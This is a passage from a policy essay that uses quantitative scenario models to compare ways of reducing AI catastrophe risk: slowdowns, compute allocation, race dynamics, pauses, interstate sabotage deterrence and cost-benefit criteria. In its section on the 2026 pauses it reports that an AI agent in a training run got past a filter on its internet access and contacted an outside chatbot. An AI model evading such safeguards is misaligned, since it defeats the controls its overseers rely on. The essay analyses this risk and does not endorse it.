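| 30 months | Cuts the total hazard by 20% | 0.96 | 62% |
| 30 months | Cuts the total hazard by 40% | 0.72 | 51% |

If researchers learn nothing, the extra year makes catastrophe more likely. The slowdown is worthwhile only if the added time cuts the total hazard by more than 20 percent.

Unlike a slowdown, a full pause stops step risk for as long as it lasts, but state risk continues at the level set by the most capable system in use.

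### Who gives up compute for safety

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes both kinds of hazard in its scenario of an 18-month takeoff. A laboratory at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and 45 percent into serving customers. It can expand safety research by taking compute from serving customers, which leaves the arrival date of every new capability unchanged, or from capability research, which slows development.

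Halving the share of compute for capability research delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22. The delay is short partly because the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so it falls by only 29 percent at first. The laboratory's compute also doubles every six months, so a delayed laboratory has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

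Taking compute from capability research helps safety by giving researchers more time to learn before each dangerous system arrives. In the case Gan examines most closely, this reduces hazard by 25 percent more than taking the same amount of compute from customers. But customers also lose from a slowdown. They wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research would have released at the end of the takeoff. How much they lose depends on how much of that compute they could have used.

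| Share of compute that customers can use after the takeoff | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | The same, if capability research gives it up | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The two sources of safety funding cost the same if customers can use 63.5 percent of the compute after the takeoff. If they can use less, slowing development is cheaper.

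The answer also depends on the share of compute that research already uses. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it is cheaper no matter how much customers can use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That points towards slowing research, although the 73 percent includes free users and some safety work.

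When the extra compute for safety comes from customer services, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14, as already described. A constant safety share of about 15 percent would achieve most of this reduction, lowering the risk from 75 to 58 percent, and better timing adds the rest. To reach 51 percent, the laboratory puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. In both cases, customers lose 11.5 percent of their services over the takeoff. With that loss, slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. A slowdown would matter much more if customers gave up 69 percent of their services. The risk would then be 30 percent without a slowdown and between 14.5 and 21 percent with one.

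All these numbers describe a scenario that rests partly on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a guess that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the pause to have this effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The benefit of a pause is therefore an input to the model, so the model can't be evidence that a pause works. It can show how much the results depend on that input. If safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as this, compute taken from capability research would cut hazard by less than compute taken from customers.

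### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator could limit the hazard itself and let developers decide how to comply. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. That cap is loose, because if three companies stayed at it for 18 months, the total hazard would be 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe would be 42 percent.

A developer could take so long to meet a tight limit that a rival overtakes it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines when a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline represents the time a rival would need to catch up, assumed to be about a year.

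Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of the final system at the end of the takeoff would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. If safety research is as productive as in the allocation model and gets all the laboratory's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. Research can therefore be less productive than assumed, but if its productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, the laboratory cannot keep both promises under any policy.

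Meeting this minimum isn't enough, because the laboratory also needs compute to develop the system. Gan proposes a policy he calls "learn-then-replay":

1. For 12 months the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and holds its systems at a fixed level of ability.
2. It then follows the original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so it needs only 12.5 percent of it for capability research instead of 50. The rest goes to safety.

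This policy achieves both promised results if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent.

The drawback is that customers get nothing for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services, because the laboratory serves them fully afterwards, but few companies could survive two and a half years without revenue. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with seven and a half months of learning reduces customers' five-year loss to 4.1 percent.

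A ceiling on risk makes the risk predictable but leaves the dates of development uncertain. Rules that fix how a laboratory divides its compute make the dates predictable, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. An inspector can at least observe compute, whereas a ceiling requires someone to measure the hazard of a system that does not yet exist.

### When one developer holds back

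*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that when philosophy students first grasp the argument about existential risk from superintelligence, they often ask why anyone is still building it. The usual reply is that if one side does not build it, another will. Whether this justifies racing depends on how the two sides differ and how they respond to each other.

Suppose a careful laboratory has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first, and its rival has a 40 percent chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 25 percent. Suppose the careful laboratory then takes extra precautions that halve its own risk to 5 percent but lower its chance of winning to 20 percent. The overall risk rises to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 33 percent. The precautions would have lowered the overall risk only if the laboratory had kept at least a 43 percent chance of winning.

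The result changes if the careful laboratory's restraint relaxes the competition enough for the rival to cut its own risk. If the rival's risk falls from 40 to 25 percent, the total risk falls to 21 percent, even though the rival usually wins. The objection that restraint hands rivals the lead also does not apply to a laboratory that is no safer than its competitors. If both laboratories start at 40 percent and one cuts its risk to 10 percent, the total risk falls to 34 percent, even if that laboratory's chance of winning drops to 20 percent.

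In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied how much caution teams would choose in such a race. Each team wants to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other. One likely reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how little caution it would have to give up to win.

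People in a laboratory experiment behaved similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a two-player race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The setback affected only that player, so the experiment is weak evidence about a catastrophe that would also hit the loser.

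A catastrophe that would hit every developer may deter racing even less than one that would hit only the developer that caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a disaster would harm all developers equally, it cancels out when each compares racing with waiting, leaving only the fear of coming second. This holds only if a developer believes its own choice barely changes the chance of disaster, so the argument fits the last of many racers better than one of two leaders.

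*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, each shifts towards speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too.

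Limiting firms' resources can backfire. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few competitors they may also make it safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and precautions. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is hard to reconcile with compute restrictions that reduce every developer's hardware.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors mean more danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players whose activity threatens everyone once it passes an unknown threshold. The most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. The main danger comes from having two competitors instead of one, and further competitors make the group less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper with the opposite result, so the difference comes from how the models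 describe the danger. A regulator shouldn't rely on either result alone to decide whether to encourage mergers.

### When restraint can last

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, but only once the more capable firm exceeds what safety knowledge can handle.

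A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at rate *β*. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. The table shows which behaviour is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | Example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
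|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing, or pacing by both | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing by both | Above 1 |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this alone. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, when the rival never intended to pace, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both racing. An agreement, or even a credible announcement, could move them to the safer outcome, and neither would then want to leave it.

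Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay within safe limits then give up less growth. Funding safety research could therefore reduce the risk in two ways, by producing knowledge and by making restraint more attractive. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model internally for months before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that makes cheating worthwhile. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if rivals discover hidden progress soon enough.

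This differs from the finding that information makes races more dangerous because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions only once. Real laboratories can also respond, so openness about internal models seems more likely to help than to harm if the laboratories take the danger seriously. A firm that thinks the hazard is low will race no matter how much it knows about its rival.

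*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster laboratories develop AI when they compete. In the same scenario as before, three racing laboratories complete the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the probability of catastrophe falls by less than it would under the common rule.

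Sixty-nine months is 51 months later than under racing, a delay much longer than the one-year lead assumed for the deadline. A common rule for American laboratories alone would therefore let a foreign rival overtake all of them, unless the rival slowed down too. The estimate also depends on how strongly Gan assumes the laboratories compete. He sets that strength so that they choose the research share he started with, so the model isn't independent evidence of how hard laboratories are racing.

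### The proposals to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He thought this could give safety work another year or two. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), his essay set out three steps: independent evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

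Evaluators can shorten the time a laboratory's progress stays hidden, which is one of the conditions for restraint to last, but they do not slow development by themselves. The steps that would directly affect its speed require others to agree, and no laboratory has taken them alone.

According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing frontier AI development. This is a smaller request than a pause, and a government that has not decided whether to slow development could still agree to it.

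The AI Futures Project offers more specific rules, which Gan summarises.

| Option | Example | What an overseer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the laboratory classifies its compute |
| Older models for research | Researchers may use only AI models that are nine months old | Which models researchers use |
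| Ceiling on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

How much a pause helps safety research depends on where the compute goes. In Gan's scenario, safety research runs at half its usual speed if all compute goes to customers, but at more than twice its usual speed if the compute freed from capability research goes to safety. Two pauses of equal length could therefore differ by a factor of four in how much people learn.

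The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. Under the same scenario's assumptions, the takeoff would then last about 33 months instead of 18. This delay of about 15 months is longer than the one year the plan can allow, given its own estimate of a rival's progress. Gan has to leave 7.7 percent for capability research to keep the delay within a year.

Restricting laboratories to older models for AI research targets self-improvement most directly, because older models speed up that research less. It may also be the easiest limit to evade, since a laboratory could train its older model on the newer one's answers and keep the old name.

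Critics of these ideas, such as the writer Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms from competition. Donald Trump, who had already disagreed with Amodei, vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Gan notes that the White House accord of the same day sets no limit on the speed of development. Its audits may improve safety, but each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

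ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position is reasonable if laboratories notice danger in time and would themselves suffer all the harm it causes. The race models give reason to doubt the second condition, because a company that delays loses customers while everyone benefits from the delay.

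### The pauses of 2026

Laboratories did stop some of their work in 2026. Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

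OpenAI stopped valuable work twice within three months, though no law required it and its rivals had not promised to do the same, so competition does not make every pause impossible. But both pauses followed failures of its own security and ended, or were meant to end, when it had fixed them. A laboratory that stops to repair its controls can expect to keep most of its lead. The pauses are weaker evidence that a laboratory would stop because its next system might be too capable, if its controls were working and it had no date for resuming.

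These pauses were also short. By Gan's figures, if safety research continued at its usual rate, a six-week pause at the start of the takeoff would lower a 75 percent risk to about 71 percent, and a two-week pause would lower it to about 74 percent. The longer delays in the proposals would have to withstand much greater commercial pressure. As OpenAI's restriction on Astra showed, pausing one system can also leave the total amount of training almost unchanged.

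### Sabotage between states

Governments face the same race with higher stakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect voluntary pauses by companies to change this. They propose that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disrupt the project. They could degrade its training runs with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strike its data centres.

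Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project because they are in danger whether it fails or succeeds. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone suffers, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the others. They think the leading powers already face this threat of sabotage, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them.

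The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness. A nuclear aggressor expects to be destroyed, but a state whose AI project is sabotaged loses mainly hardware and time. Let G be what a state gains if its project succeeds and L what it loses if rivals sabotage it, both compared with holding back. If *p* is the chance that sabotage works, the threat deters the state only if

*p* × L > (1 − *p*) × G, or *p* > G ÷ (G + L)

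If a project's backers would gain 10 from success and lose 2 from sabotage, rivals need a better than 83 percent chance of stopping the project to deter them. When success would bring dominance and sabotage would only damage a data centre, sabotage has to be almost certain to work for the threat to deter.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) weaken this objection by doubting that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. If that made success worth only 2 in the example, a 50 percent chance of sabotage would be enough. They also argue that racing raises the risk of nuclear instability and undermines safety research, so no state gains by it. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence.

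States would also have to agree on when a project becomes threatening. Laboratories hand their research over to AI gradually, so no single event marks the start of a bid for dominance. Rivals that strike too early attack an ordinary company, but if they wait too long, the developer may already have copies of a dangerous model that run on a few chips. Either mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Fear of sabotage also gives every government a reason to hide its projects, as Barrett and Baum warned about covert action generally.

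Sabotage may still help enforce an agreement that states have already made. Fudenberg and Koh report that the AI Futures Project also considers threats against data centres as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China. An agreement would at least define a violation in advance and provide inspectors to confirm it.

### Giving up superintelligence, and the cost of waiting

Relinquishment means deciding not to build superintelligence. It removes the remaining step risk. Existing systems still carry state risk, but this falls as researchers learn to make them safer. If relinquishment held everywhere and forever, it would lower the probability of a superintelligence catastrophe more than any other intervention.

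A worldwide ban has to hold for a very long time, though. If it has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it collapses within 50 years is 64 percent. With a 0.5 percent yearly chance, it is 22 percent. A ban that collapsed would still have some value, since whoever then built superintelligence could use decades of additional safety research. But people would have to continue that research while the ban made it seem less urgent.

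If only cautious developers relinquish frontier development, those who remain are the ones most willing to take risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the related point that developers who are prepared to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. Relinquishment by a single laboratory therefore reduces the risk mainly if it persuades others to follow or if that laboratory was unusually dangerous.

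Even a universal ban has a downside, so the question of how long to wait remains. As Gan describes it, Bostrom's 2026 work on timing weighs the safety gained by waiting against the hazard of waiting (state hazard). A month's pause is worthwhile if it removes more future hazard than it adds in the present. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start of the takeoff adds about 0.002 of state hazard and removes about 0.115 of later hazard. Near the end, state hazard is about 0.6 a month and new knowledge can reduce little of the hazard still to come, because little remains, so the same pause would do more harm than good.

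That favours an early pause only if early research is as useful as later research. Researchers may learn more from stronger models, and in a multi-phase version of Bostrom's model, a later pause can be worth more. The best time to pause would then be when systems are capable enough for researchers to learn from but not yet so dangerous that each month of waiting adds much risk.

Waiting can be dangerous for reasons other than AI, because people die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance of dying from such a disease this year, and building superintelligence now would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A year's delay improves that person's chance of survival only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe to below 19.2 percent. For someone with a 6 percent chance of dying, the delay would have to lower it to below 14.9 percent.

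As safety researchers run out of easy discoveries, each further year of delay reduces the risk by less, so someone who considers only people alive today will eventually prefer to stop waiting. Someone who also considers future generations will wait much longer, because a delay does those generations little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent them from existing.

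## By what criteria should the options be compared?

Slowing development competes with safety research, oversight and the other options for money, skilled staff and political support. Decision makers can compare them by three methods:

- Cost-effectiveness analysis identifies the option that lowers the risk most per dollar, or the cheapest way to reach a fixed target.
- Cost-benefit analysis puts a value in money on the catastrophe averted and recommends any option whose benefits exceed its costs.
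- Multi-criteria analysis scores each option on several objectives, such as safety, cost and speed, without converting them all into money.

### Why leave the catastrophe unpriced?

Barrett and Baum suggest cost-effectiveness analysis partly because it is uncertain how much value to place on preventing human extinction. Another reason is that a safe superintelligence might solve so many of society's problems that its value would be at least as large as the loss from extinction. If a superintelligence were sentient, analysts might also have to count its preferences or experiences.

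Barrett and Baum compare relinquishment with safety research. Relinquishment might greatly reduce the risk, but it could be expensive to enforce, and people would lose the benefits of superintelligence and of related, narrower AI. These drawbacks also make governments less likely to adopt a ban. Safety research may lower the risk with much smaller drawbacks, so it could be more cost-effective.

Suppose relinquishment lowers a 25 percent risk by 20 percentage points at a cost of $2 trillion, while research lowers it by 4 points for $5 billion. Research is then 80 times as effective per dollar but leaves a risk of 21 percent. A government that wants the risk below 10 percent would have to choose relinquishment. Choosing a target or budget therefore still requires deciding how much safety is worth. Estimating relinquishment's cost requires a similar judgment, because most of that cost may be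 the lost benefits of superintelligence, which are as hard to price as extinction.

Scoring avoids prices, but the ranking can depend on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose officials score each option from 0 to 10 on effect, cost, speed and reversibility, then take the average. Safety research might get 10, 8, 4 and 7, an average of 7.25. Doing nothing gets 0 for effect and 10 for everything else, so it wins with 7.5. If effect counts for half of the total and the other criteria share the rest equally, research wins by 8.2 to 5. Officials should therefore publish their weights, and exclude any option with too small an effect before they add up the scores.

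### How much is it worth spending?

Only cost-benefit analysis can show how large the budget should be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied it to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), at first counting only people already alive. United States agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

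Jones derives a formula for the best share of GDP to spend, *s*:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

- *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
- *δ* is the risk of extinction.
- *V* is the value of an average person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *V* is roughly $10 million ÷ $56,000, or 180. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η* and 1 percent for *δ*, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. The country should then spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

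This estimate ignores the fact that both *η* and *δ* change as spending rises. Jones's full model describes the risk as

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × e^(−*αx*)]

Here *x* is spending, *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of the risk that money can remove, and *α* is how effectively spending removes that share. The main case assumes a one-time risk of 1 percent, realised after ten years. Money can remove half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

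| Change from the main case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to those alive today also count | 29.5% |

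Spending is lower both when money is very ineffective, because it achieves little, and when money is very effective, because less is needed.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollar spent brings about three dollars of benefit. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, that dollar would bring about 30 cents of benefit, so the country should spend nothing.

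The effectiveness estimates are the weakest inputs, since nobody has evidence of what spending a year's GDP would achieve. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year. That is roughly $500 million for each of the 600 or so people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, far more than they could use quickly.

The cost of reducing risk can also be lost economic output, not just research grants. Jones's comparison is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He does not claim that this was the right amount. A slowdown or compute limit would reduce a country's output too, so his figures are more useful as a guide to how much output is worth giving up than as a budget for laboratories.

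### Growth against the risk of extinction

Giving up economic output is harder to justify if AI would make people much richer or healthier. Jones examines this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), supposing that using advanced AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction.

The answer depends on how much people gain from extra consumption once they are rich. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

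A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. In Jones's model, people should use the AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that limit is 10. If *γ* is 1, they reach it after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high, and they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the limit is 5, and the ratio is already higher than that, so they should never start using the AI.

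A second version of the model has a single, immediate risk and allows AI to improve medicine. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Halving the death rate matters so much because it doubles life expectancy, from 100 to 200 years in the model, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If *γ* is 2 or 3, the 25.4 percent risk calculated from Baum and colleagues' figures would be far too high to accept for higher income alone, but just acceptable if AI also doubled life expectancy. Estimates of what relinquishment would sacrifice therefore depend on what superintelligence could do for medicine.

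Jones compares using the AI with never using it. He acknowledges that he leaves out safety investment and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Using the AI can be better than never using it but worse than waiting five years. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people would consider extinction worse.

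### Thorstad's objections to astronomical values

Some philosophers value reducing the risk far more highly because they count everybody who might ever live. In 2013, Bostrom imagined one billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, a total of 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives. By this reasoning, almost any useful intervention would justify almost any cost.

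The philosopher David Thorstad disputes such calculations in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He points out that Bostrom's figure concerns the cumulative risk over a billion years. For even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, while well-known estimates for the present century are between 15 and 20 percent. People today can lower the risk in their own century but have little influence over the risk in the ten million centuries that follow.

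Thorstad also objects that these calculations ignore the possibility that people saved from one catastrophe may die in another. He recalculates Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would lower the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent of its original level.

| Assumption | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
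| Humanity also faces a total extinction risk of 20% per century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| In addition, the programme lowers the risk only in this century | $35,000 to $100,000 |

For comparison, he puts the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that far fewer people may be born than Earth could hold. Demographers he cites project only 20 to 30 billion future births if birth rates keep falling, even without a catastrophe. That is about two million times fewer than the 5 × 10¹⁶ lives that the philosopher William MacAskill used to illustrate the size of the future, which is the number Earth could hold over 500 million years.

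In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad reaches a more surprising result. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value that survival secures is *v* ÷ *r*. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it is worth

*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *f* × *v*

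Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to protect, and these two effects cancel out.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century. If it stays at that level, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 centuries of human life. If it drops to 0.1 percent in every later century, the same reduction is worth 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10 centuries, 200 times as much. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Someone who expects a safe superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers has a reason to disagree with him.

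These objections hardly affect the choice between AI interventions. If each intervention lowers this century's risk of the same catastrophe, a smaller future reduces all their benefits by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. The objections do matter when deciding how much to spend in total and when comparing AI interventions with other causes.

Even if only people alive today count, a cheap enough intervention would still be worth funding. Eight billion people with 40 years left to live have 320 billion years of life ahead of them. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk would therefore save 3.2 billion years in expectation, worth $320 billion at the charities' price of $100 per year of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme does badly by this standard because its $250 billion buys a reduction of about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The dispute is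 then about how much risk money can remove, since the calculation no longer depends on distant generations.

Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without giving special weight to the far future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the astronomical value of the far future, because this would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

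### A test for each criterion

Neither a price nor a ratio captures everything a decision maker needs to know. Seven criteria cover most of it.

| Criterion | Test | An option that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Recalculate the total risk with the option in place. Does it fall noticeably? | Confinement that harms an AI's learning of values as much as it helps containment |
| Chance of adoption | Have the people who must agree ever accepted a comparable cost? | A treaty that no major power supports |
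| Cost, including lost benefits | Add up public spending, companies' losses, and the benefits that people would miss or get later. Is the total acceptable? | A permanent ban, if safe AI would soon have cured major diseases |
| Time to take effect | Would it work before the earliest plausible date for superintelligence? | A ten-year training programme, if superintelligence could arrive in five |
| Reversibility | Could a later government undo it within a year or two? | Destroying the factories that make advanced chips |
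| Effect on other dangers | If it works as planned, does anyone gain the power to dominate others, or a reason to attack? | Licences that leave a single laboratory at the frontier |
| Dependence on other measures | How much of the effect remains if nobody adopts anything else? | A duty to use safety methods that nobody has developed |

How the chance of adoption should count depends on who is choosing. A foundation that campaigns for an audit law has to allow for the chance that legislators will reject it. The legislators should not rate the law lower for that reason, since they decide whether it passes. If every government refused to consider a treaty because the others might not sign, their low estimates of its chances would help cause it to fail.

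Reversibility matters because people may learn that they chose badly. A government can end a pause, but nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. A temporary restriction therefore leaves both choices open, an advantage that its average effect does not show. The advantage disappears if the restriction creates interests or institutions that make it permanent.

The criteria also overlap, so analysts can easily count the same drawback twice. For example, political resistance to an option's high cost makes adoption less likely. If the estimated chance of adoption already reflects that resistance, subtracting more points for it would exaggerate its effect.

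### Four options on the same baseline

The four options below start from the baseline of 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or 25.4 percent. Their effects, chances and costs are all invented.

- Capability control lowers the probability that containment fails from 0.51 to 0.31, but raises the probability that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe from 0.55 to 0.65.
- Safety research lowers the probability of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.45.
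- Oversight lowers the probability that containment fails to 0.46 and the probability that humans fail to make the goals safe to 0.50.
- A compute limit lowers the chance that anyone creates the system from 1 to 0.8.

With capability control, for instance, the risk is 0.31 × 0.65 × 0.905, or 18.2 percent, so the cut is 7.1 percentage points. The expected cut accounts for the chance of adoption. In the last column, the sponsor is assumed to pay the full cost even if the attempt fails.

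| Option | Cut if adopted (points) | Chance of adoption | Expected cut (points) | Cost ($ billion) | Expected cut per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | 7.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Safety research | 4.6 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Oversight | 4.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.37 |
| Compute limit | 5.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.01 |

Capability control has the largest effect if adopted. Safety research has the largest expected effect because it is the most likely to go ahead. Oversight is the best value for money. The compute limit ranks second by effect if adopted and last by the other two measures. If sponsors paid only for adopted options, the chance of adoption would cancel out of the last column, and oversight would still lead with 2.3 points per billion.

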